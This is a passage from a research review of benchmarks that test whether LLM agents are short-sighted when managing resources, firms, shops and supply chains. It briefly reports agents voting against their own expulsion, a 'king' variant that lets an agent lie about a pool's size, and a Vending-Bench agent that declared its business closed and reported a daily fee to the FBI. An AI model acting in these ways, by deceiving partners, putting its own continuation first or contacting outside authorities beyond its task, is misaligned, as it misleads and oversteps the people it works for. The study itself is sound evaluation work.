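An agent that votes against its own expulsion has an obvious conflict of interest. It is harder to explain why agents that would have been spared also approved such laws only 18% of the time, when the lake usually collapsed on everyone afterwards. They may have considered only the current round, or they may have objected to expelling a companion. In a separate experiment with fixed ballots, the models reported ethical concern on more than 90% of the ballots. Extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5%, always with a smaller group surviving. A starting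 treasury of 100 units had the same effect on the rate, but nearly always with all five agents surviving.

One of Rehm's experiments bears on how voters weigh time. Voters saw different versions of the same expulsion law. When the law would remove one unnamed agent at once, 15% approved. When the removal would come in a later round and the preview named no one, 55% approved, even though most voters who gave reasons mentioned the removal. Models that give later harm less weight would vote this way. But the later removal also depended on a future crisis, so voters may have hoped it would never happen.

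### One agent alone

An agent managing a resource alone has no other agents to distrust. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four single-agent tasks. Each model had 10 trials of 100 steps per task. At each step, the model received the rules, the full record of its actions and rewards, and the current state, then answered with one or two whole numbers.

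In the sustainability task, the model harvests from a stock of at most 20 units that regrows according to

next stock = min(20, (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1)

A full stock can supply 5 units at every step indefinitely, but once emptied it supplies only about 1 unit a step. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested so much that it reduced later yields, which was short-sighted because no other agent was drawing on the stock. GPT-4o mini harvested too little. In one trial it repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 until the end, an average of 3 a step, even though the stock was full and grew back completely after each harvest.

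The more dramatic failures came in the tasks with two quantities. In one, the model had to keep two levels close to a target while both drifted at random. It earned a little for whatever it added, but once a level was more than 10 units off target, it lost 10 points for each unit of the difference. Both models handled a single level well. With two levels, GPT-4o mini sometimes did well for dozens of steps and then began raising one without limit. In one trial that level ended nearly 11,000 units above its target. In another task, the model divided 10 units a step between two goals, each with diminishing returns, and was penalized for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the same goal at every step from 11 to 100.

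Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimiser that maximises one quantity at the expense of everything else. Short-sightedness doesn't explain it, because a planner that considered only the immediate reward would have stopped. When GPT-4o mini added 6 units to a level that ended the step 27 above target, it earned 6 points and lost 270 in the same step. At the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku's trial, adding 10 units to the neglected goal would have immediately earned nearly seven times as much as adding 10 more to the favoured one, and would also have reduced the penalty. The researchers suspect that the models had started to copy their own recent actions, which resembles the frequency bias that Schmied and colleagues measured in a small Gemma2 model.

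Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often any of this happened. They published annotated examples and the raw records, and say only that some trials went well throughout and many went well for tens of steps. The sustainability task shows that a lone agent can over-harvest, but with two old models and no failure rates, it doesn't show that current agents tend to.

### A king who moves last

Stronger evidence of short-sightedness comes, oddly, from a test with several agents. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that limit, for up to 12 rounds, and collapses if less than $12 remains. In one version all four are equal and can take up to $30 a round. In the others, one agent moves last and sees what the rest have taken. A "boss" has the same limit of $30, while a "king" can take everything that remains. In a final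 version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. These are the shares of runs that lasted 12 rounds, for six of the 11 models:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
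| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results in the first column look much better than GovSim's, but the rewards differ. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking $3 earns it 1 but immediately reduces its share of what is left by 0.75, so the temptation to take is much weaker than in GovSim's lake.

The same formula can be used to judge the choices of the king, the agent in the dominant role. Borah quotes a GPT-4o mini king that found $78 left and took $72 to maximise its payoff. It earned 24 for the money it took and 1.5 for the $6 it left, and it destroyed the pool. Had it taken nothing, it would have earned 19.5, and the pool would have grown back to $120. In the next round the other three agents could have taken at most $90 in total, leaving the king at least $30, worth another 10. Waiting one round was therefore worth at least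 29.5, against 25.5 for taking the money immediately. If the others had carried on as before, the king would have earned about 240 by being patient for 12 rounds.

No conflict of interest can justify that choice, and impatience is an unlikely cause, because even in the worst case waiting is worth more at any discount factor above 0.6 a round. The models could also recognize the better plan. When asked to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan with a higher total, all six answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time. But that question described both plans, as the money questions did, whereas the king had to think of the sustainable plan itself. That leaves one-step planning as the explanation, since $72 brings in almost 26, the most that a single round can yield.

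GPT-5 agents playing the king's subjects took more than their share in 64% of their decisions. Some reasoned that restraint was pointless because the king could seize whatever they left, and they may have been right. In the best runs, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until round 12 and then took a large share, which is the right way to play near the end of the game.

An agent is short-sighted if restraint would have benefited it whatever the others did. The king meets this standard, and so does Claude 3.5 Haiku, which over-harvested with no other agents present. The Qwen agents that each asked for half the pool do not, since they planned ahead but failed to coordinate. Neither do voters who reject their own expulsion. The 2024 GovSim collapses and the drained energy reserve remain undecided, because each agent's best choice depended on what it expected from the rest. Abels and colleagues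 remove that uncertainty by pairing a model with a scripted partner in a resource game of one to five rounds, so any remaining error is the model's.

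## Too little investment, stock and cash in simulated firms

A harvester can protect a lake by taking less, but the manager of a firm often has to spend money on something that brings in nothing yet. Productive investment, such as a new machine, lowers this period's result and raises later ones. Stock ordered ahead ties up money before customers want the goods, but without it the firm may have nothing to sell until the next delivery. A cash reserve costs interest, or the growth the money could have paid for, but it carries the firm through months when it spends more than it earns.

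A short-sighted manager puts too little money into investment, stock and cash reserves, or does so too late. But a bad result doesn't prove short-sightedness, because a manager can also put too much into the future. Idle cash earns nothing, a machine bought in the final year never pays for itself, and unsold goods pile up. Agents can also fail through inactivity or by forgetting a constraint, which are separate faults covered in the next section. A choice is short-sighted only if it made the agent better off at the time, or at least spared it a cost, but left it worse off over the whole horizon.

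### Cash that arrives months after the request

A profitable firm can still run out of money. In *Factory-simulator* (2026), a team of GPT-6.1 Terra agents ended one run with a profit but a negative cash balance, while customers still owed the factory about 212,000.

A cash reserve works like insurance. Suppose a firm worth $100 million borrows $20 million at 6%, which costs $1.2 million a year, and keeps the money in the bank. If the reserve cuts the yearly chance of bankruptcy from 10% to 5%, it saves $5 million a year on average. But in any single month the firm pays $100,000 and will probably see no benefit, so an agent that plans only one step ahead would reject the loan.

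*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents build such a reserve. In its simulator, EnterpriseArena, the agent is chief financial officer of a consumer lender for 132 months. The firm starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. If its cash falls below zero in any month, the run ends with a score of zero.

Each month the agent can take one action: close the books to produce accurate accounts, ask for outside money, or pass. Before acting, it can make up to 20 enquiries about its cash, records, markets or a forecast. The conversation restarts every month, so the agent has to keep its plans in a notepad.

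A request for money may fail. If it succeeds, 70% to 100% of the requested amount arrives one to six months later. Loans succeed more often than share sales but add interest and repayments to later months. Selling shares adds no such costs, but each successful sale lowers the next sale's chance of success by a quarter.

The delay means an agent has to act long before it is in trouble. Suppose the firm loses $2 million a month and each request has an even chance of success. To survive the longest delay, the firm needs a request to succeed while it still has $12 million. To fit in three attempts by then, it has to make the first with $16 million left, eight months before the cash would run out. There is still a one-in-eight chance that all three attempts fail.

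Han and colleagues tested eleven models, mostly over five runs each, and two finance professionals with at least 8 and 14 years of experience. Amounts are averages in millions of dollars:

| Manager | Runs that lasted 132 months | Average months | Money raised | Highest cash balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 131 | 207 | 181 | 152 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 92 | 100 | 79 |
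| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 62 | 54 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 73 | 78 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 31 | 56 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 68 | 27 | 52 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 26 | 52 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 and four others | 0% | 38 to 50 | 0 to 11 | 39 to 45 | 0 |

The first version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* reports that 16% of model runs survived, but its results average 19% across the eleven models. The average is 16% only without Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reported survival rate of 50% is impossible with five runs. A row of averages in the same results gives 26% because it includes the humans. The latest version covers 23 models and four agent frameworks, and reports that 15.4% of runs survived. Larger models still did not reliably beat smaller ones.

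Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened for the firm. The humans had prepared by building up cash in the first 20 months, to a peak above $150 million. On average, their balance never fell below $14.3 million, almost what they started with. The action counts imply that they made about three successful requests of roughly $70 million each, compared with about four of $24 million each for Qwen3.5-9B, the best model.

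Han and colleagues write that most other models stayed near the initial $15 million, but every model's highest balance averaged at least $38 million. Llama 3.3 70B reached $38.8 million without raising any money. The firm's cash therefore grew for a while without fundraising and then drained away. An agent that judged its need for money by its current balance would have seen the least need while conditions were still good for raising it.

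GPT-5.4 seems to have made this mistake. At the start of one run, it read that lending had used up $52 million in the past year and concluded that the firm would soon have to slow its growth or raise capital. It dropped the concern after running a 12-month forecast on default assumptions, which showed cash doubling to $30.6 million. It passed in every month that followed. By month 27, cash had fallen from $40.3 million to $34.4 million in three months. At that rate the money would last about 17 more months, nearly three times the longest funding delay. But GPT-5.4 made no enquiries that month and reasoned from an old balance.

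The early decision was short-sighted because it relied on a 12-month forecast in a 132-month task. The later behavior was closer to inactivity. Qwen3.5-397B, by contrast, ran forecasts throughout, but they were wrong. It never closed the books, so it didn't check its assumptions against accurate accounts, and it asked for money only when the cash was nearly gone.

Even the best model's success is weak evidence of foresight. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, Qwen3.5-9B made its first request for money by month 3. The money then served as a reserve, but the model's stated reason for requesting it was to expand lending, not to prepare for a downturn.

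The models that failed seem to have missed the danger rather than chosen a small gain now over a larger one later. An early reserve would have cost them very little, so by going without one they lost a large later gain and got almost nothing in return. EnterpriseArena's score is five times the last year's revenue plus remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each enquiry. It doesn't subtract debt or charge for new shares. GPT-5.4 gave dilution (the loss to existing owners when a firm sells new shares) as a reason not to raise money, but dilution affected neither the score nor the firm's survival.

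The same scoring rule inflates the humans' lead, because about $137 million of their $152 million score was cash and they had raised $207 million from outside. Survival is the better measure. Han and colleagues also did not test a rule-based baseline, such as asking for money every month until the firm holds $100 million. A firm following that rule might survive without any forecasting.

A reserve may have to last well beyond the first downturn. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes a version of the simulator with crises in months 32, 59 and 112. In the last crisis, borrowers repay only 40% of what they owe and new capital is extremely hard to get. An agent that waits until then to ask for money will probably fail, even if its forecasts have become good.

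### Investment that pays back over many rounds

Unlike a reserve, a productive asset earns income every period. Suppose a machine costs 6 and adds 2 to each later round's income. In a ten-round game, buying it in round 1 brings in 18 over the next nine rounds, for a net gain of 12. Buying it in round 8 brings in 4, for a net loss of 2. A one-step planner never buys the machine, because in the round of purchase it only costs money. A good planner buys early and stops when too few rounds remain to earn back the price.

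*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) tests this with an adaptation of the board game Sidereal Confluence. Players own converters that turn some resources into others, but they lack some of the inputs. Each turn they trade, run their converters and then bid in secret for colonies and technologies, which are permanent assets. The score is based only on the value of what a player holds at the end, with no discounting (δ = 1), so impatience has no justification.

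The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In some games the same model played every seat, and in a 20-game tournament different models played each other. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best in the same-model games.

Feng and colleagues describe one game in which each of the agent's turns looked defensible. It saved its resources, kept a balanced inventory and avoided impossible actions. But it didn't acquire productive assets early, so it had little to build on mid-game and was poorly placed to score at the end. This fits short-sightedness well, since saving resources improves the current position and buying an asset worsens it.

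This is only one example. Feng and colleagues don't count how often the pattern occurred, and nobody replayed the game with earlier investment to measure the loss. The agent may also have tried to buy assets but lost the auctions, or misjudged the assets' value.

In the trades that Feng and colleagues examined, agents sometimes overpaid for Ships, the currency used in the auctions. GPT-4o mini gave three units of Industry for one Ship, although the listed values were 3 and 1. Claude Opus 4 offered two Food for a Ship with half their listed value. Feng and colleagues treat these as valuation errors, but paying extra for Ships can make sense if they win an asset that earns enough later. An agent that cares only about the current turn has little use for Ships, so these agents were willing to pay for the means to invest, even if they paid too much.

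*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured investment over a much longer horizon. Each agent runs a football club for 20 seasons against 15 scripted clubs. It signs players, negotiates contracts, picks teams and decides how much to spend on facilities and a youth academy, which both take years to bring benefits. A run has about 340 to 400 decision points. The agent starts a new conversation at each one, where it has a summary of the current situation, a searchable archive and its own notebook.

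The score combines honours won across all 20 seasons, growth in the club's net worth and the value of its players. Each part has diminishing returns, so a first league title adds 17.7 points and a second adds 8.7. An agent fired by the board can restart up to three times, but restarting lowers its score.

Fifteen models, averaged over three runs each, scored between 36.9 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 90.9 (Claude Fable 5). A script that followed sensible fixed rules scored 17.1, and one that did nothing scored −0.9. Another script, which could read hidden facts such as players' true ability and sellers' lowest prices, scored 95.5. Of six first-time human players, two finished, scoring 74.6 and 60.0, and their boards fired the other four for good. These comparisons don't show how much any model lost through short-sightedness, because the rule-based script did worse than every model and the best script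 had information that no model had.

#### When to stop investing

In FM-Bench, a model's total spending on facilities had no relation to its score, so the benchmark provides no evidence that the models invested too little in them. The timing mattered more. Wang and colleagues counted how often each model invested in facilities or promoted youth players. Claude Fable 5 averaged 2.4 such actions a season in seasons 2 to 16 and 0.8 in the last four seasons, while GPT-5.6 Terra cut back from 1.4 to 0.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in season 19.

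Models that cut back more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between the change and the score. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1, and with 15 models one has to be at least about 0.52 in either direction to pass the usual test against chance. Cutting back near the end is a correct end-game effect. A model that keeps building pays for benefits that come after the last season, which is the opposite fault to short-sightedness. The small Qwen model made the same mistake when it chose a ten-year payment despite a two-year deadline. Continuing to build loses less than the machine example suggests, because facilities also count towards the club's net worth.

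#### When holding cash is the mistake

Too much cash hurts the score in FM-Bench, whereas a large reserve kept a firm alive in EnterpriseArena. Wang and colleagues divided each club's cash at the end of a season by its net worth. The ratio averaged 80% for Claude Fable 5, 134% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 196% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It can exceed 100% because cash beyond three times the yearly wage bill counts at only 30% of its value in net worth. Models with higher ratios tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.50.

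Wang and colleagues attribute this to short-sightedness, arguing that holding cash is safe at the time and hurts the club only seasons later. The scoring rule doesn't fully support that explanation. If a club has 10 million in excess cash, that cash adds 3 million to its recorded net worth. If the club spends it on a player at a fair price, the player adds 8 million, because players count at 80%, so recorded net worth immediately rises by 5 million. By that measure, a club that hoards cash gives up a present gain as well as a later one. It may still be avoiding higher wages or the risk of a bad signing.

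Some of the idle cash may also be money that the models tried and failed to spend. Sellers hid their lowest prices and raised them after rejecting a bid, and the typical model made 30 offers for each completed signing. A club whose bids keep failing accumulates cash even if its manager wants to invest. The correlation is also partly built in, because excess cash directly lowers the score.

Claude Opus 4.8 at least understood the problem. In a separate run where all the models shared one league, it wrote in its notebook in season 10 that it should spend idle cash on better players, and in season 19 that its reserves counted at a discount and should go into young players. It still finished with about 2,100 million in idle cash. It had worked out the right plan but didn't follow through, which resembles the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma2.

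#### Early success and later cost

Contracts also require foresight, since their end dates are known years ahead. Claude Fable 5 typically opened renewal talks 18 months before a contract expired, while Claude Opus 4.8 typically opened them only 10 months before. Opus left 20% of its talks until the last six months, compared with 4% for Fable. Putting off a renewal avoids a decision and perhaps a higher wage now but risks losing the player later, so late renewals fit short-sightedness. But the correlation between early talks and score was only 0.45, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the consequences of late talks. *GM League Arena* (2026), which covers four sports, also makes players more expensive to keep after a team succeeds, so winning teams need to save for later contracts.

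Early scores predicted final results poorly. In one of the three simulated worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score after both 5 and 10 seasons but finished 12th. The correlation between the ranking after 5 seasons and the final ranking was only 0.19. A five-season test would therefore have favoured different models. However, an early lead doesn't prove that a model sacrificed later results to get it.

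Gemini 3 Flash's run in the shared league is better evidence of that. After five seasons it was top of the table but had a net worth of −6 million, which fell to −77 million by season 10. Claude Fable 5 was second after five seasons, with a net worth of 326 million. Gemini made twice as many decisions as Fable, and in each crisis its notebook entries returned to that season's problems. Its board fired it twice, and it finished 13th of 16, while Fable finished first. Gemini won early matches at the expense of the club's finances, so it gave up a larger later gain for a smaller present one. But this was a single run, and the model does not always manage a club this way. Against scripted clubs it averaged 79.1 and held the least idle cash of any model.

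### Ordering before customers arrive

Goods take time to arrive, so a manager has to order before knowing what customers will want. A sensible order depends on expected sales, the stock in the shop, and goods ordered but not yet received. It is easy to leave out the undelivered goods, and doing so has large effects.

Suppose a shop sells 4 units a week, aims to end each week with 12 in stock and waits three weeks for a delivery. One week it sells 8. It then needs 4 extra units, once. If the manager looks only at the stock in the shop, the shortage still seems to be there the next week and the week after, so the manager orders the same 4 extra units three times:

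| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stock at the end of the week | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Order, ignoring undelivered goods | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order, counting undelivered goods | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The supplier sees orders double for three weeks and then stop, although customers bought more in only one week. If the supplier makes the same mistake, its own orders will swing even more. This is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than customer demand and the variation grows at each step away from the customer.

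*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with the Beer Distribution Game, a standard exercise for managers. Four agents act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer for 20 rounds. Customer demand varies randomly between 0 and 8 units a round. Deliveries take two rounds and production takes three. Each unit in storage costs 0.5 a round, and each unit of unmet demand costs 1.

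The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, along with two models that reason at greater length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They ran each setup 32 times. The bullwhip effect appeared in every team, and in teams of identical agents the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82%. A simple rule that adjusts its target stock to recent demand and subtracts goods on the way showed no significant bullwhip effect. (A later section covers agents that combine a language model with an inventory formula.)

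Jiang and colleagues use "myopia" to mean giving too little weight to goods on order. They fitted an equation to predict each order, in which a_I is the effect of a unit in stock and a_N is the effect of a unit on order. A unit on order will soon be in stock, so both should reduce the next order equally, and a_N should equal a_I. But a_N was greater than a_I in every setup, so a unit on order reduced the next order too little. People make the same error in this game.

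This kind of myopia is a failure of lookahead rather than a preference for the present. An agent that orders the same goods twice has misjudged the next state. Placing an order costs nothing in this game, so the agent saves nothing at the time by ordering twice, and it later pays to store the extra goods. Missing information could also contribute. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds beyond what was in the current message, so they could count undelivered goods correctly only if that message listed all of them.

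Jiang and colleagues also describe the agents as self-interested. When they gave a stronger model to one agent above the retailer in the supply chain, that agent's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. However, they had instructed each agent to minimise cost and to decide solely from its own local state, so an agent that ignored the other three was following instructions. This result isn't evidence of short-sightedness either, because the extra cost fell on other agents and not on the agent's own later rounds.

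In a second version of the test, every agent could see the stock and unmet orders of all four. Total costs fell in every team:

| Model used by all four agents | Own information only | Shared information | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | 27% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that shared information corrects both myopia and self-interest. Their measurements contradict the claim about myopia, because the agents still gave too little weight to goods on order in every setup with shared information. The savings must have come at least partly from something else. Seeing the other agents' stock could help an agent tell a real rise in demand from a panic order. But agents with shared information were also told to make "globally optimal decisions". Without a test that changes only the information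 or only the goal, we can't tell how much each contributed to the savings.

Longer reasoning also reduced costs. With only their own information, the DeepSeek-R1 agents had 35% lower costs than the DeepSeek-V3 agents, and GPT-5's costs were 12% below GPT-4.1's. Despite their lower costs, the stronger models still gave too little weight to goods on order.

A pilot study, *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, found a similar weakness in a simpler system with no other agents. A production manager decides each day for 25 days how much enters a process with two stocks, trying to match the output to a target. ChatGPT agents did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a rule based on Little's Law. Under this law, the average number of units in a process equals their rate of flow through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there.

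For example, if each unit takes four days to finish and the target is 10 units a day, the process should hold 40 units. A manager who starts with an empty process and adds 10 units a day gets no output for the first four days. If the manager responds by adding 20 a day, output will later rise to twice the target. The manager overshoots by reacting to today's shortfall and ignoring the units already in the process. The pilot shows that the agents managed badly, but not that they gained anything in the early days by doing so.

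## Telling short-sightedness from other causes of failure

A low final balance doesn't show why an agent did badly. Suppose a shop has nothing to sell in week nine. A short-sighted agent might have skipped an order in week six to keep that week's cash balance high. But the shelves would be just as empty for any of these reasons:

- Inactivity: the agent had stopped managing the shop and placed no orders.
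- A forgotten rule: it ordered in week eight, no longer taking into account that deliveries take two weeks.
- An arithmetic error: it ordered on time but bought 40 units where its own plan required 400.
- A bad forecast: it expected few customers.
- Weak execution: it chose the right order, but the software rejected it and the agent never sent it again.

Only the short-sighted agent got a better balance in week six in return. To find out which fault occurred, a tester can read the agent's records or change one thing in the test and run it again.

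### Failure over 50 days as well as 500

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) changed the length of the test. Its agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They set prices, buy advertising, pay for research and negotiate with large customers. The score is the cash left on the last day, and a negative balance ends the run. Most spending takes effect at once, while revenue arrives weeks later, so a short-sighted agent should do badly.

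The researchers ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results:

| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | none shown | $15.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
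| Grok 4.20 and three others | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The rule baseline fixes its prices, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to recent use. The researchers tried many settings for it and kept the best, which gave it an advantage over the models.

Agents that fail mainly because they neglect the distant future should do better in shorter runs. Chen and colleagues cut the run to 50 days and asked agents to finish with as much cash as possible, but no model they tested ended above its starting balance. They conclude that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal.

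This is good evidence that the long horizon isn't the only obstacle, but it doesn't rule out short-sightedness over 500 days. A company with no customers may be unable to earn back its early spending in 50 days. If so, the best plan would be to spend as little as possible and finish just below $1 million. An agent that spent heavily on growth would have made the opposite mistake to short-sightedness, paying for benefits that come after the run ends. Running the rule baseline over the same 50 days would help show whether a profit was possible.

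Bad forecasts are another likely cause. Every simulated week, the agents predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were far more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. An agent that wrongly expects money to arrive next month can overspend even if it weighs next month as heavily as this one. But this comparison covers only five models from the top and bottom of the ranking, so a general difference in ability could explain both the bad forecasts and the bankruptcies.

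The software around a model also affects its performance. When the researchers ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two products built mainly for programming, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The models and the company were the same, so a difference in the models' own short-sightedness can't explain the drop.

### Agents that stop acting

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents stay active. Eight models ran an online shop for 365 simulated days and could act every 12 hours. Each model did three runs in each of two agent frameworks, ReAct (a minimal loop) and Hermes (which adds tools for memory, planning and code).

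The researchers calculated the share of these chances in which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools, and took the lowest share over any 30 days as the score. Human participants scored 100%, while the models' averages ranged from 11% to 99%. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its chances in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. One Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, although it still had useful options, and did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 chances.

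Inactivity lowers later profits, as short-sightedness does, but here it brought almost no immediate benefit. The shop buys a product only after a customer orders it, so an agent saves almost nothing by leaving a listing slot empty.

Activity alone didn't make a shop successful either. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had the highest average final assets of any model, RMB 59,460, even though its lowest 30-day activity was 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct had a lowest activity of 99% and finished with RMB 40,890. A rule baseline that acted at every chance made RMB 24,480, while three people with no experience of online selling averaged RMB 217,610.

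In two of the runs, an agent's actions are misleading without its notes. In one, a Qwen3.7-Max agent on day 282 misremembered day 285 as the last day and stopped filling empty slots with new products, although 83 days remained. This would have been reasonable three days before the end, but an observer who saw only the agent's actions would think that it didn't care about the future.

In the other run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would bring more customers to the rest, and it kept that belief in its memory. It cut its range from 47 products to three over about nine months. It gave up immediate sales for sales it expected later, so the failure came from a false belief rather than short-sightedness.

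Some passivity is harder to classify. In CEO-Bench's best Claude Opus 4.8 run, the agent tried many things early, then did less once it had a comfortable cash balance, and the company ended with no customers. The passive runs in EnterpriseArena also began while cash was plentiful. An agent that reacts only to present trouble will behave this way. It neglects the future, even if it never chose a smaller gain now over a larger one later.

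### Breakdowns and full memories

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an older test, shows more extreme inactivity. It gave agents $500 to run one vending machine and charged them $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

The breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried and failed to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. It then started trying to solve a problem that didn't exist, when it only needed to wait a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

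Backlund and Petersson examined whether full memories caused these breakdowns. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (about 20,000 words). For nine models, the researchers compared the average day the memory filled up with the average day sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled up.

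The paper concludes that growing input can't fully explain the decline, but this doesn't rule out a role for memory. Once the memory is full, the input stops growing but the oldest messages begin to drop out. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, three of them within a week, so lost information could have contributed. There are two reasons to doubt that it was the main cause. The delivery mistake doesn't require any forgetting, and GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000.

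Removing a cost does not necessarily make an agent take more initiative. With no daily fee, the same model, GPT-4o mini, sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

The leading models no longer break down in this way. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to the first test, runs for a simulated year and also starts with $500. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182, and the tenth-ranked model had $7,343. These amounts aren't directly comparable with the 2025 results, because the new version has harsher suppliers, better planning tools and a different score. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at low prices.

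The new score counts only the bank balance, so unsold stock is worth nothing at the end. An agent that lets its shelves run empty in the final days is acting correctly, given that the run is about to end.

### Broken bookings and low prices

Taking on work that clashes with earlier promises looks clearly short-sighted, since the agent gains a customer today and pays compensation later. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on running a camping equipment rental shop over 200 days. Some customers book ahead and others walk in. Returned equipment needs cleaning and can't go out again the same day.

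Each model ran the shop once in each of two simulated worlds. The rule baseline, called Calendar, charges fixed prices and accepts any profitable booking that fits its schedule. The figures are averages over the two worlds. Reliability is the share of bookings that the shop honoured, leaving out those that customers cancelled:

| Manager | Value created (CNY) | Bookings served | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
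| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,557 | 254 | 96% |
| Calendar (rule baseline) | 1,120 | 157 | 92% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 947 | 207 | 94% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 736 | 263 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 636 | 297 | 91% |
| Kimi K3 | 155 | 239 | 81% |
| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 244 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 295 | 79% |

Only GPT 6.1 Sol beat Calendar in both worlds. Four models lost to it in both, including Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek, which served nearly twice as many bookings.

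The researchers checked whether each newly confirmed booking left an earlier one short of equipment. It did in roughly 14% to 20% of relevant confirmations by DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo, and in 2% to 5% of those by the other three models.

DeepSeek's records suggest that it inconsistently applied the rule of allowing time for cleaning between rentals, not that it gave too little weight to later customers. It repeatedly planned to rent out equipment on the day of its return, although at other times it had correctly allowed for cleaning. Late in one season, it noted that a booking needed three chairs and only one would be ready. The booking was already confirmed for the day the other chairs were due back, so DeepSeek took this as proof that same-day reuse was allowed and saved that conclusion in its notes. The chairs came back on time, but they were still being cleaned when the customer arrived.

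The same model could give up money now to earn more later when it detected the conflict. Two of its bookings, worth CNY 13.20 and CNY 73.50, needed the same sleeping bag and pad. It paid CNY 7.86 in compensation to cancel the cheaper one and later served the other. A one-step planner wouldn't have paid to cancel a booking before it had to.

Claude Opus 5.5 mostly kept its promises but charged too little. Huang and colleagues found 77 bookings that Opus and GPT 6.1 Sol had both served, with the same customer, equipment and dates. Opus charged less in 75 of them, and its total rent on these bookings was 30% to 37% lower. In its notes, Opus repeatedly recommended lower prices after a customer had rejected a quote.

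The discounts were a pricing error because these customers had accepted the higher price from Sol, so the discounts lost money immediately. The discounts also had a later cost, because the cheap bookings tied up equipment. Opus rented out tables, chairs and cookware for four days at CNY 33, while Sol got CNY 60. Opus then turned down other offers because the cookware was taken.

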